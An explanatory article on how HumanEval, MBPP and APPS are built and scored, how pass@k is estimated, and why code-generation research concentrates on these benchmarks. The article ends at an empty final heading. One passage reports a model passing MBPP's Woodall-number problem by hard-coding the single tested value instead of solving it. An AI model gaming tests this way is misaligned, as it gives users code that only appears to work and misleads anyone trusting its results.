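# Why HumanEval, MBPP and APPS dominate evaluations of code-generating language models, and what that does to findings

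## The three benchmarks and how they score code

A code-generating language model takes a description of a programming task, usually in English, and writes a program to match it. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Most tasks in this field are function-level, meaning the model must write one self-contained function or short program. Koohestani, de Bekker and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking AI Models in Software Engineering*, found 273 benchmarks for software engineering, about a third of them for code generation, but described HumanEval and MBPP as the two standard ones for writing code. Both are sets of short Python exercises from the summer of 2021. APPS, a larger and harder set from the same year, is a distant third.

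Dataset concentration means that a few benchmarks account for most of the evaluations in a field. Its effects on findings depend on details that a score leaves out, such as where the problems came from and how many of the scoring tests the model sees. The three papers that introduced the benchmarks set most of these details. Two came from company laboratories (OpenAI and Google Research) and one from universities.

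### Three sets of Python problems

*Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first of the three benchmarks, APPS, in May 2021. Hendrycks and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to track whether models could turn an arbitrary written specification into working Python, much as companies test job applicants. In July, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval together with Codex, the OpenAI model whose descendants powered the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) followed in August with MBPP, short for Mostly Basic Programming Problems, which a Google Research team built to see how well general language models could write short programs.

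| | HumanEval | MBPP | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in total | 164 | 974 | 10,000 |
| Problems in the original test portion | 164 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Source | Hand-written at OpenAI | Crowdworkers at Google | Practice and competition websites |
| Task description | Function header and docstring | Usually one sentence | 293 words on average |
| Unit tests per problem | 7.7 on average | 3 | 21.2 on average in the test portion |
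| Tests the model sees | Worked examples, some of which repeat tests | All three | Worked examples in the problem statement |

The OpenAI team wrote HumanEval's problems by hand because Codex had trained on code from 54 million GitHub repositories, and GitHub holds solutions to many published exercises. For each problem, the model receives a function header and a docstring, the note at the top of a Python function that describes what it does. The model does not see the reference solution, which is the answer the benchmark treats as correct, or the unit tests, which are small programs that run the generated code on a chosen input and check the output.

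Anyone can download the hidden tests, though, and some of them repeat examples from the docstrings. In the copy of the dataset that OpenAI hosts on the sharing site Hugging Face, eight of the thirteen tests for problem 31, a check for prime numbers, repeat docstring examples.

MBPP has no hidden tests. Google recruited crowdworkers with basic Python knowledge to write short problem statements, each with a function that solves it and three checks written as Python `assert` statements. The standard prompt contains the statement and all three checks, so a model could in principle pass with a program that works only on the test inputs. Austin and colleagues found their largest model doing this on a problem about Woodall numbers, an integer sequence. Only one of the three checks used a real Woodall number, 383, and the model's function returned True for 383 and False for everything else. They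 judged such cases rare. When the prompt showed one check instead of three, the model solved only three fewer problems, which suggests that it mostly ignored the checks.

MBPP's crowdworkers could consult the internet, and their problems lean heavily towards arithmetic and lists. In a random sample of 100 problems, 58 were mathematical and 43 involved list processing (a problem could count under both), while 2 centred on data structures other than lists and strings. Half of the reference solutions are five lines or shorter. Some problem statements were too vague to answer, such as one about counting the squares in a rectangle, so the Google team checked and edited a subset of 426 problems by hand. MBPP has therefore existed in two versions from the start, the full set and the edited subset.

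APPS stands for Automated Programming Progress Standard. Its makers scraped problems, human solutions and tests from seven sites, including Codeforces, Kattis and LeetCode, then removed near-duplicates and problems that needed a picture. They sorted the rest into three levels using each site's own difficulty ratings. The test half has 1,000 introductory problems, 3,000 interview-level problems and 1,000 competition problems. A few problems supply a function header to fill in, but nearly all require a whole program that reads its input as text and prints an answer. In the master's thesis *Dr. Boot*, van der Vleuten (2023) counted 4,962 whole-program problems among the 5,000 in the test half.

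The table's average of 21.2 tests per APPS problem covers only the test half. The average over all 10,000 problems, which some later reviews cite, is 13.2, so the training half has only about five tests per problem. Most problem statements include worked examples, which can be the same as the hidden tests. Van der Vleuten found that the two matched exactly in 89 of 1,951 problems from the training half, and suspected many more where only the formatting differed.

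### One problem, from prompt to verdict

HumanEval's first problem, number 0, is called `has_close_elements`. Its prompt is a function header and a docstring. The function takes a list of numbers and a threshold, and should report whether any two numbers in the list are closer together than the threshold. The prompt gives two examples. For the list 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and a threshold of 0.5, the answer is False. For the list 1.0, 2.8, 3.0, 4.0, 5.0, 2.0 and a threshold of 0.3, the answer is True, because 2.8 and 3.0 are 0.2 apart.

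Suppose a model continues with this:

```python
    for i in range(len(numbers) - 1):
        if abs(numbers[i] - numbers[i + 1]) < threshold:
            return True
    return False
```

The program looks reasonable and gets both examples right, but it wrongly compares each number only with the next one in the list.

An evaluation harness is the software that prompts a model, extracts its code, runs the tests and computes the score. HumanEval's official harness is OpenAI's *human eval*. It joins the model's lines to the prompt and calls the finished function on seven hidden tests. The first two pass. The third supplies the list 1.0, 2.0, 5.9, 4.0, 5.0 with a threshold of 0.95. The right answer is True because 5.9 and 5.0 are only 0.9 apart, but they are not adjacent in the list, so the program returns False. This one failure is enough for the harness to record "failed" (the other possible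 verdicts are "passed" and "timed out"). The program would have passed five of the seven tests, but HumanEval gives no partial credit.

Running model-written code on one's own machine carries some risk. OpenAI ships the harness with the line that executes programs switched off, so that users have to read a warning before they turn it on.

### Why tests replaced text comparison

Adding one line to sort the list first would repair the program above, because the closest pair would then always be adjacent. The reference solution instead compares every number with every other. A metric based on similarity to the reference would therefore give the buggy and repaired programs almost the same score, and might score both low because they differ from OpenAI's solution.

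Before 2021 most researchers used scores of this kind, usually BLEU, which comes from machine translation. BLEU counts how many short runs of words or symbols in the output also occur in the reference, and it penalises outputs that are too short. Evtikhiev and Sokolov (2022), in *Out of the BLEU*, listed thirteen papers and systems from 2016 to 2022, ten of which reported BLEU. A variant called CodeBLEU also compares the programs' syntax and data flow, but it still measures similarity to one reference text.

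The basic objection to exact-match scoring is that a task has many correct programs. In *SPoC*, a Stanford project on translating line-by-line pseudocode into C++, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) pointed out that `if (b)` does the same thing as `if (b == true)` when b is a true-or-false variable, yet exact-match scoring counts the difference as an error. They ran the translated code against tests instead.

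All three 2021 papers then reported evidence against BLEU from their own data. On APPS, Hendrycks and colleagues compared a GPT-2 model of 0.1 billion parameters with GPT-Neo, which has 2.7 billion. GPT-Neo passed more tests at every level of difficulty, but its BLEU scores were lower on interview problems and on competition problems (29.3 against 30.2). Both models' BLEU scores also rose as the problems got harder and the models solved fewer of them. On HumanEval, Chen and colleagues plotted the BLEU scores of right and wrong Codex programs for four randomly chosen problems and found that the two groups overlapped heavily. Austin and colleagues found little correlation between BLEU scores and correctness on MBPP.

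These researchers were introducing test-based benchmarks, so they had some interest in the result. Evtikhiev and Sokolov, who worked at the programming-tools company JetBrains, instead asked software developers to grade the output of several models from 0 to 4. They compared those grades with BLEU and five other similarity scores. On a set of Python one-liners, a gap of less than five points out of 100 on any of the six scores did not reliably show which model the developers preferred. Published papers had claimed that one model was better than another based on much smaller gaps.

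Passing the tests shows only that a program is right on the tested inputs, so a wrong program can pass as a false positive. Scoring by execution also takes a lot of work to set up. Evtikhiev and Sokolov doubted that it would fully replace text comparison, because researchers would need a carefully built dataset for every new setting.

### Pass@k

A language model picks its output partly at random, so the same prompt can yield a correct program on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Pass@k, which accounts for this variation, is the estimated probability that at least one of k generated programs passes all of a problem's unit tests, averaged over the problems in the benchmark.

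Chen and colleagues credit pass@k to the SPoC paper, but Kulal and colleagues reported a slightly different measure there. Their system could try up to a fixed number of programs on public tests, then had to choose one, which was also run on the hidden tests. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k programs passes the hidden tests, as if someone who already knew those tests had chosen the best program.

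If each program a model writes for a problem passes with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Since p is unknown, this probability has to be estimated. One obvious method is to generate exactly k programs and check whether any passes, but each problem then contributes only a 0 or a 1, so the total varies a lot from run to run. Another is to generate n programs, count the c that pass, and use c/n in place of p, but the result is too low on average. Because the curve (1 − x)^k bends upward, errors in the estimate of p raise the estimated chance of failure more than they lower it.

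The solution that Chen and colleagues adopted is to generate n programs, with n at least as large as k, and then consider every possible group of k among them. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things out of a, with the value 0 when b is larger than a. There are C(n, k) groups in all. A group contains no correct program only if all its members come from the n − c failures, and there are C(n − c, k) groups like that. The share of groups with at least one success is the estimate:

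```
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

If n = 10 and c = 3, the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.30 for k = 1, which is the share of programs that passed. For k = 5, 21 of the 252 possible groups contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Substituting 0.3 for p would give 1 − 0.7^5, or about 0.83. This is lower because it treats the k programs as drawn with replacement, so the same failing program can be drawn twice.

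The formula is unbiased, meaning that it gives the right answer on average over repeated runs. The number of passing programs c follows a binomial distribution, so the expected value of the fraction is a sum over the possible counts i, from 0 to n − k:

```
E[ C(n−c, k) / C(n, k) ]
   = Σ  C(n−i, k) / C(n, k) × C(n, i) × p^i × (1−p)^(n−i)
   = Σ  C(n−k, i) × p^i × (1−p)^(n−i)
   = (1−p)^k × Σ  C(n−k, i) × p^i × (1−p)^(n−k−i)
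   = (1−p)^k
```

The second line uses the identity C(n−i, k) × C(n, i) = C(n, k) × C(n−k, i). The last sum is 1 because it adds the probabilities of every possible outcome of n − k attempts. Less formally, any particular group of k programs is k independent attempts, which all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Averaging over many such groups reduces the estimate's variance without changing its expected value.

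Estimating pass@k this way takes a lot of computation. The OpenAI team generated n = 200 programs per problem, or 32,800 for all 164 problems. They also found that the best setting for the model's randomness depends on k. For a mid-sized Codex model, a low value (0.2) was best for pass@1 and a high one (0.8) for pass@100, since varied attempts help when only one has to succeed.

### The two original measures in APPS

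Hendrycks and colleagues scored one program per problem and did not use pass@k. Let P be the number of problems, T the number of tests for a given problem and t the number of those that the program passes. They defined:

```
test-case average = (1/P) × sum of t/T over all problems
strict accuracy   = (1/P) × number of problems with t = T
```

The buggy `has_close_elements` program would count as 5/7, or about 0.71, in the test-case average and as 0 in strict accuracy. With one program per problem, strict accuracy is the same as pass@1.

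APPS included a lenient measure, the test-case average, because models in early 2021 solved almost no problems completely and strict accuracy could have hidden real progress. Its creators expected researchers to drop the measure once models improved. Chen and colleagues dropped it within two months and reported their own APPS results as pass@k. The average can also overstate how well a program works, because when the only possible outputs are YES and NO, a program that always prints the same word will pass some of the tests.

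### The first published scores

The scores below are out of date, and Koohestani and colleagues report that recent models score close to 100% on HumanEval. The early scores still show how far apart results on the three benchmarks were at first, and how much a score depends on the number of attempts.

| Benchmark | Model (parameters) | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Codex (12 billion) | 28.8% | 72.3% within 100 |
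| HumanEval | GPT-J (6 billion) | 11.6% | 27.7% within 100 |
| MBPP | Google model (137 billion) | 15–17% | 59.6% within 80 |
| APPS, introductory | GPT-Neo (2.7 billion) | 3.9% | 5.5% within 5 |
| APPS, introductory | Codex (12 billion) | 4.1% | 25.0% within 1,000 |

The abstract of the Codex paper gives a score of 70.2% for 100 attempts, but its results table gives 72.3%. GPT-3, the general model OpenAI started from, solved no HumanEval problems and 3 out of 5,000 on APPS.

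MBPP's 59.6% is the share of problems for which at least one of 80 programs passed, so it should be compared with pass@80 scores, not with Codex's 28.8%. Austin and colleagues argued that the figure is relevant in practice because a user who already has the three checks can run them and discard the programs that fail. The Codex results on APPS support this kind of filtering. When Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 programs per problem and kept those that passed the examples in the problem statement, a single program chosen from those solved 22.8% of introductory problems, compared with 4.1% without the filter.

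### Size, difficulty and source

Each HumanEval problem counts for 0.6 of a percentage point. If we treat the 164 problems as a random sample from a larger pool of similar ones, a model that solves half of them has a standard error of about 3.9 points. At the same solve rate, the standard error is 2.2 points for the 500 test problems of MBPP and 0.7 for the 5,000 of APPS. A small lead on HumanEval is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another, unless other results support it.

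HumanEval and MBPP are also easy by the standards of working programmers. In *PythonSaga*, Yadav, Beniwal and Singh (2024) had five computer science postgraduates rate all of HumanEval and 164 random problems from MBPP. By majority vote, 84.8% of the HumanEval problems were easy and one (0.6%) was hard. In the MBPP sample, 89.6% were easy and none were hard. Codex's success rate on HumanEval was seven times its rate on introductory APPS problems, which suggests a wide gap between these exercises and APPS. Part of that gap comes from format, since APPS mostly requires complete programs that read and print text, which Codex had seen less of in training. Austin and colleagues also suspected that the style of competition problems obscures the algorithm a solver needs.

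The source of a benchmark's problems matters most because it affects whether a model has already seen them. The APPS problems were public before the benchmark existed, and Chen and colleagues knew of more than ten public repositories with solutions to problems from Codeforces, one of APPS's sources. The crowdworkers behind MBPP wrote new problems but could look things up online. HumanEval's problems were the most likely to be unseen, at least in July 2021. OpenAI then published the prompts, reference solutions and tests on GitHub, which had also supplied Codex's training data.

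## How often studies use the three benchmarks

Two literature reviews have counted how many papers use HumanEval, MBPP and APPS, and a third gives a broader figure for public datasets of this kind. HumanEval comes first in both counts and MBPP second, with APPS well behind. In the review that covers only code generation, 29 of the 52 studies that used any benchmark used HumanEval. Nearly all of this evidence concerns academic papers. AI laboratories also publish benchmark scores when they release models, but none of the three reviews counts those reports separately.

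### What the reviews counted

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected the largest sample, 461 papers, for *Software Development Life Cycle Perspective*. They searched four academic databases for papers since 2022 on language models in software engineering, picked 321 of the 1,347 results by hand, and added 140 by following citations. HumanEval appears in 62 of the 461 papers (13%), MBPP in 46 (10%) and APPS in 23 (5%).

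Those percentages are low because most of software engineering is not code generation. The sample includes work on requirements, bug detection, program repair and other tasks for which HumanEval would not be useful. Wang and colleagues do not report how many of the papers tested code generation, so the share among those papers alone cannot be calculated. Even so, HumanEval and MBPP each appear in more papers than the leading benchmark for any other task. APPS appears in 23 papers, fewer than the 26 that use Spider, a benchmark for turning English questions into database queries.

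The sample also leans towards prominent work, because Wang and colleagues prioritized papers from influential journals and conferences, and preprints with many citations or GitHub stars.

*LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation* (Rasheed, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviews a narrower field, in which several language-model agents with different roles work together on a program. It covers 74 peer-reviewed papers and 40 items of grey literature, such as blog posts, preprints and company reports. Of these 114 studies, 52 used benchmarks, and they used 37 different ones. HumanEval appears in 29 studies, MBPP in 18 and APPS in 6. SWE-bench, a repository-level benchmark built from real GitHub issues, also appears in 6.

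There are two reasons to treat these numbers as approximate. First, the review's inclusion criteria list HumanEval, SWE-bench, APPS and MBPP as examples of a suitable evaluation, which could have tilted the sample towards studies that use them. This bias is probably modest, because the criteria also allow other programming tasks and 62 of the 114 studies used no benchmark. Second, the review's table of benchmarks includes only 45 distinct studies, not 52. If 45 is the right total, HumanEval's share rises from 56% to 64%.

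We can learn little about industry from this review, because the same table includes only 6 of the 40 grey-literature items. Five of those six used HumanEval.

Concentration looks weaker in research on faulty code. Gao, Tahir and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code*, reviewed 72 studies from well-ranked journals and conferences, which they found through a search in April 2025. They sorted the studies by where the programming tasks came from:

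| Source of tasks | Share of the 72 studies |
|---|---|
| Established public datasets | 44% |
| Self-constructed datasets | 12.5% |
| Community platforms | 12.5% |
| Programming competition sites | 10% |
| Coursework and other teaching tasks | 10% |
| Not specified | 11% |

Gao and colleagues name HumanEval, MBPP, APPS and DevGPT as examples of the public datasets, but don't give a separate figure for each. DevGPT is a collection of real conversations between developers and ChatGPT, so it has little in common with the other three. The categories add up to 100%, which suggests that each study was counted in only one. If so, fewer than 44% of these studies relied mainly on HumanEval, MBPP or APPS.

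### Three measures of concentration

The percentages so far are shares of studies. Since a study can use several benchmarks, these shares can add up to more than 100%, and they do not show how much of a field's testing goes to each benchmark. An alternative is to count every pairing of a study with a benchmark as one use, and divide by the total number of uses:

```
share of studies = studies that use the benchmark / studies in the sample
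share of uses    = studies that use the benchmark / total uses of all benchmarks
```

The counts in the table from Rasheed and colleagues add up to 112 uses, or about two benchmarks per study. (Their text and table disagree on a few of the smaller counts. The calculations here follow the table.)

| Benchmark | Studies | Share of the 52 studies | Share of the 112 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 29 | 56% | 26% |
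| MBPP | 18 | 35% | 16% |
| APPS | 6 | 12% | 5% |
| SWE-bench | 6 | 12% | 5% |
| The other 33 benchmarks | 53 uses | – | 47% |

HumanEval, MBPP and APPS together account for 53 of the 112 uses, or 47%. This understates how often researchers test on the same problems, because eight of the other benchmarks, with 17 uses between them, are derived from HumanEval or MBPP. HumanEval-ET and MBPP-ET, for example, keep the original problems and add test cases. Including all eight derived benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP account for 64 uses, or 57%, excluding APPS.

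A third measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of wealth. It is 0 if every benchmark has the same number of uses, and it approaches 1 as a single benchmark takes all of them. To calculate it, sort the n benchmarks from least to most used and write x_i for the number of uses of the i-th:

```
G = 2 × Σ (i × x_i) / (n × Σ x_i) − (n + 1) / n

  = 2 × 3,271 / (37 × 112) − 38 / 37

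  ≈ 0.55
```

Much of that inequality comes from rarely used benchmarks, since 20 of the 37 were used once and another 9 twice.

The Gini coefficient of 0.55 is hard to compare with values from other fields. *LAND* (2026), a study of datasets for neuromorphic (brain-inspired) computing, reports a coefficient of 0.65 for the citations that datasets received in 2025. That calculation covers all the datasets available in a given year, whereas ours leaves out every benchmark that no study in the sample used. Adding 198 unused benchmarks, which would bring the total from 37 to 235, would raise our coefficient to 0.93 with no change in which benchmarks the studies used. The shares are easier to interpret because they do not depend on how many unused benchmarks are counted.

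### How many benchmarks exist

*Position* (Cao, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which argues for stricter standards in benchmark construction, has the largest catalogue so far, with 672 code benchmarks from 2014 to 2025, 235 of them for code generation. *Assessing and Advancing Benchmarks for Evaluating Large Language Models in Software Engineering* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) found 291 benchmarks released before June 2025. Koohestani and colleagues, whose total of 273 appeared earlier, searched for benchmarks from January 2014 to August 2025.

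| Review | All benchmarks | For code generation | New in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koohestani and colleagues | 273 | about 94 | 71 |
| Hu and colleagues | 291 | 102 | 81 |
| Cao and colleagues | 672 | 235 | 210 |

The longer period explains part of the gap, since Cao and colleagues count 316 new benchmarks in 2025 alone. But their figure for 2024 is also nearly three times that of Koohestani and colleagues, so the reviews must differ in which benchmarks they include. Koohestani and colleagues checked that each benchmark was publicly available. Hu and colleagues required that someone had already used each one to evaluate a language model. The catalogue of 672 contains benchmarks that are not publicly available, including some whose web pages have disappeared.

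By any of these counts, researchers can choose from roughly a hundred or more code-generation benchmarks. Most are recent. Hu and colleagues count 30 new software-engineering benchmarks in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 81 in 2024.

Some of this variety is superficial, because new benchmarks often reuse old problems. Cao and colleagues traced which benchmarks supplied material for others and found that HumanEval was the most common source, with at least 15 benchmarks derived from it, and MBPP was second. Koohestani and colleagues list 13 variants of HumanEval, including translations into other programming languages and versions with more tests. A researcher who switches from HumanEval to one of these is still working with largely the same 164 exercises.

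### Python's share

HumanEval, MBPP and APPS all test Python, and so do most other code benchmarks. Wang and colleagues found Python in 103 of their 178 benchmarks (58%), compared with 65 for Java and 60 for C and C++. *Surveying the Benchmarking Landscape of Large Language Models in Code Intelligence*, which covers 156 benchmarks in papers from January 2020 to June 2025, puts Python's share at 77%.

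Cao and colleagues report that 409 of their benchmarks, or 71.5%, include Python. But 409 is 61% of 672. The 71.5% figure fits a total of 572, which still appears in several places in the paper and seems to be left over from an earlier draft. The count of 409 may also be left over, in which case it could omit up to 100 Python benchmarks and the true share would be between 61% and 76%.

Python probably has a larger lead in benchmark use than in the list of available benchmarks. In the multi-agent review, 90 of the 112 uses (80%) involve benchmarks that Rasheed and colleagues label as Python only. A few of these labels are wrong (HumanEvalFix, for instance, covers six languages), but correcting them would lower the figure by only a few points. Among the studies of bugs in AI-generated code, which more often took tasks from other sources, 61% covered Python and 41% covered Java, with some covering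 both.

The preference for Python does not extend to all code generation research. *Automatic code generation techniques* reviews 76 studies and also covers older approaches, the most common of which were tools that turn a design model of a system into code. Of the 76 studies, 57% used Java.

### What the counts cannot show

The counts from these reviews can't be added together, because the same paper can appear in more than one review. The 62, 46 and 23 papers that Wang and colleagues report within a single review may also be largely the same papers. Between 62 and 131 of their 461 papers (13% to 28%) therefore used at least one of the three benchmarks. The lower figure assumes that every paper that used MBPP or APPS also used HumanEval, and the higher figure assumes that no paper used more than one.

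A paper can also use a dataset without testing on it. *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains models on APPS+, a cleaned version of APPS, and tests them only on other benchmarks. A reviewer who counts every appearance of a dataset would wrongly count this paper as an APPS evaluation. This is less of a problem for HumanEval, which has no training portion.

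The searches are also old by the standards of this field. Gao and colleagues searched in April 2025, and Rasheed and colleagues ran their main search for peer-reviewed papers two months later. Later papers show that researchers still use all three benchmarks, although a handful of examples cannot establish how often:

- *On the Effectiveness of Training Data Optimization for LLM-based Code Generation* (2025), from December, uses APPS, MBPP and CodeContests, a set of competition problems, but not HumanEval.
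- The curriculum-learning paper, from May 2026, tests on five benchmarks. Four are HumanEval, MBPP and versions of them with more tests. The fifth, LiveCodeBench, consists of competition problems.
- *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), from June, analyses 1,968 generated programs, all of them solutions to HumanEval problems.
- *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), from September, combines MBPP and an extended HumanEval with two newer benchmarks, BigCodeBench and NaturalCodeBench.

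Neither these examples nor the reviews show whether concentration is rising or falling. Rasheed and colleagues give the number of peer-reviewed studies per year (11 in 2023, 42 in 2024 and 21 in the first half of 2025), but not which benchmarks each year's studies used. Wang and colleagues give only totals. Koohestani and colleagues report that users downloaded HumanEval 82,000 times from Hugging Face in July 2025. This shows strong interest, possibly including from companies that publish nothing, but the figure covers only one month and counts downloads rather than evaluations.

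The available yearly figures count new benchmarks, not how often studies use them. Cao and colleagues, for example, count 35 new project-level benchmarks in 2024 and 97 in 2025. Other researchers may take years to adopt these benchmarks, if they adopt them at all. To find a trend in use, someone would have to count the uses of code benchmarks separately for each year, as *LAND* does for neuromorphic datasets.

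### Which of the three dominate

HumanEval dominates academic work on code generation, at least in the 52 multi-agent studies that Rasheed and colleagues reviewed. It appears in 29 of them, and no other benchmark appears in as many as half. According to the study labels in their table, 7 of the 29 used no other benchmark, and another 12 added only MBPP, APPS or benchmarks derived from HumanEval and MBPP. The benchmark results of these 19 studies therefore rest entirely on a small family of Python problems. In software-engineering research as a whole, HumanEval is the most common benchmark but appears in only about one paper in seven.

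MBPP is a clear second in both counts, but studies mostly use it alongside HumanEval. All 18 of the multi-agent studies that used MBPP also used HumanEval. The December 2025 paper shows that a study can use one without the other, though nothing in the reviews suggests this is common. A result that holds on both benchmarks has some extra support, but MBPP adds little variety to the tasks, since it also consists of short and mostly easy Python exercises.

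The word "dominate" is hard to justify for APPS. In the broad sample, half as many papers use APPS as use MBPP. In the multi-agent sample, a third as many do, and APPS ties with SWE-bench. All six multi-agent studies that used APPS also used HumanEval, and five used all three benchmarks. Researchers seem to choose APPS mainly as a harder supplement to the other two.

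## Why researchers keep choosing the same benchmarks

Researchers can choose from roughly a hundred or more code-generation benchmarks, but they still use HumanEval most often. The best-documented explanation is that they want to compare their results with earlier ones, as some state in their papers. Studies have also measured which traits, such as leaderboards and well-known authors, go with a benchmark's popularity, but only in other fields. The remaining explanations, including low cost, pressure from reviewers and the popularity of Python, are inferences. Nearly all of this evidence comes from academic work, so we know less about why AI laboratories report scores on the same benchmarks.

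### Concentration across machine learning

Other areas of machine learning also rely on a few datasets. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) studied papers from 2015 to 2020, just before the three code benchmarks appeared. They used data from Papers With Code, a public catalogue that linked papers to the datasets they used. For each task, such as face recognition, they measured how concentrated dataset use was with the Gini coefficient. The median across tasks reached 0.60 by 2020. After controlling for each task's size and age, they estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015.

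Code generation seems about as concentrated as a typical task in that sample. Koch and colleagues corrected for small samples by multiplying each coefficient by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of datasets. The same correction raises the 0.55 for the multi-agent code studies to 0.57. This comparison is rough because the code figure pools several years. The upward trend may not apply to code, since it was weaker in natural language processing, the area closest to code generation, and even its direction there depended on the statistical model.

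A few institutions produced most of the popular datasets. Koch and colleagues traced 43,140 uses of datasets in 26,535 papers and found that more than half involved datasets from twelve institutions. Concentration across institutions, measured by the Gini coefficient, rose above 0.80. HumanEval, from OpenAI, and MBPP, from Google, fit this pattern.

Koch and colleagues suggest that large institutions can afford to build large datasets, and that researchers gain credibility by competing on a widely recognised dataset. Cost is an unlikely explanation for HumanEval, because a small university group could have written its 164 short problems. PythonSaga, a later academic benchmark, has 185 problems. Credibility is a more plausible explanation, but Koch and colleagues did not test it.

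Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, used the same catalogue to study 3,765 benchmarks in language processing and computer vision. Only about half of them had results from three or more points in time. Among the language datasets with first results in 2018, the top 22% accounted for as many papers as all the others. Ott and colleagues then compared 20 popular datasets with 20 unpopular ones:

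| | Popular | Unpopular |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with results (median) | 14 | 2 |
| Types of task (median) | 2 | 1 |
| Own leaderboard | 35% | 0% |
| First or last author at a top company or university | 50% | 20% |
| Launched as part of a competition | 10% | 15% |

All of these differences except the last were statistically significant, although 40 datasets is a small sample. Ott and colleagues also note that datasets with leaderboards may be more polished and easier to use, so the leaderboard itself might not be what attracts researchers.

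HumanEval only partly matches this profile. It came from a leading company, but it tested a single type of task, and the Hugging Face page that OpenAI maintains for it has an empty leaderboard section. Other groups built leaderboards later, such as EvalPlus, which ranks models on extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP. A leaderboard can therefore be a result of a benchmark's popularity as well as a cause of it.

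### Early release beside well-known models

HumanEval came out before nearly all of its current competitors, and its link to Codex brought it immediate attention. Other laboratories then reported HumanEval scores for their own models. Van der Vleuten's *Dr. Boot* reprints a table from the 2023 paper on phi-1, a small Microsoft model. The table lists 21 models and variants from July 2021 to June 2023. All 21, including GPT-4, have a HumanEval score, nine have an MBPP score, and there is no column for APPS.

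The phi-1 team may have left out models without a HumanEval score, so the table cannot show how many laboratories used the benchmark. But it does show that by mid-2023, developers who tested a new model on HumanEval could compare its score with those of about twenty other models without running any of them.

APPS came out two months before HumanEval but never became as popular, so early release can't be the whole explanation. The difference might be due to HumanEval's link with Codex, the size of APPS, or early models' failure to solve almost any APPS problems. These effects are hard to separate with only three benchmarks.

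The closest measurement of how well-known authors affect a benchmark's adoption comes from another field, AI safety. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined 31 benchmarks covering jailbreaks, hidden malicious instructions and made-up facts. Adoption, measured in citations per day, had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the h-index of the benchmark's most prominent author (the h-index measures how many well-cited papers a researcher has). Whether a company took part made no significant difference.

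Chu and colleagues caution that this is only a correlation, since prominent researchers may also do better work. Citations also don't reliably show how often a benchmark is used. When Ott and colleagues checked 365 papers that cited a benchmark dataset, only a small fraction reported results on it.

### Low cost and ready-made software

HumanEval takes very few resources to use. The whole dataset is an 84-kilobyte download, and a researcher who wants one program per problem needs to generate only 164.

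Small benchmarks are most useful in studies that test many models. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (Liu, Foundjem and colleagues, 2026) examines whether training models on misspelt or reworded task descriptions helps them handle similar ones. It covers 204 models, tested on 161 HumanEval problems and 427 MBPP problems. If each model writes one program per problem, that makes about 120,000 programs, not counting those for the reworded copies of the test sets. The 5,000 test problems in APPS would have required more than a million.

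Liu and colleagues had to spread their work over three servers because the queues on one were too long. But they do not mention limited computing capacity as a reason for choosing HumanEval and MBPP, so we can only infer that it influenced their choice.

The evidence that researchers value working software is better, although it again comes from the safety benchmarks. Chu and colleagues had two doctoral researchers try to run the code for each of 31 benchmarks. Only 39% of the benchmarks came with code that ran without changes. Even when the code ran, debugging and running it took about two hours on average.

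Benchmarks with runnable code received more citations per day than those with no public code (p = 0.004). Code quality scores had no significant relationship with citations. The first result could reflect the benefit of publishing any code at all, because Chu and colleagues found no clear difference in citations between benchmarks whose public code ran and those whose public code did not. Still, both results fit the idea that researchers look for a benchmark they can run and pay little attention to how well its code is written.

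Koohestani and colleagues reached a similar view of software-engineering benchmarks. A benchmark's popularity did not seem to depend strongly on good maintenance or peer review, so they suggested that visibility or convenience might matter more. They also found that 201 of the 273 benchmarks they studied had no official leaderboard. HumanEval has an advantage because it comes with OpenAI's own harness and results for many models are easy to find.

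Monthly downloads of HumanEval on Hugging Face rose from 82,000 in July 2025 to 300,374 in September 2026, which suggests that its convenience still attracts users. Automated scripts can download the same file repeatedly, so the number of users may not have grown as much.

### Comparison with earlier results

Researchers explain their benchmark choices most clearly in recent papers. Liu and colleagues built their experiments on SafeCoder, an earlier method for training models to write secure code, partly because it had published baseline results. They chose most of their models because SafeCoder's creators had already tested them.

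They also followed SafeCoder in choosing test problems, using 427 of MBPP's 974 problems and 161 of HumanEval's 164, in both cases "to be consistent with the SafeCoder". Their experiments measured whether the code worked rather than whether it was secure, so they copied these numbers for comparison and not because the two studies had the same aim.

*Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* uses 378 MBPP problems, again because earlier work did. The paper justifies its five benchmarks by saying they "have been extensively adopted in existing studies", and cites four examples. It does not explain what HumanEval or MBPP would show about the new method that other benchmarks would not.

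*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) asks researchers to compare the design of the available benchmarks and pick the most specific ones for their purpose. It also says that prior use alone cannot justify the choice of a metric, though it does not explicitly say the same about benchmarks. It still recommends established metrics whenever possible, so that later researchers can combine results from many studies. Precedent is therefore a legitimate reason under these guidelines, but researchers need to give other reasons too.

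### APPS as training data

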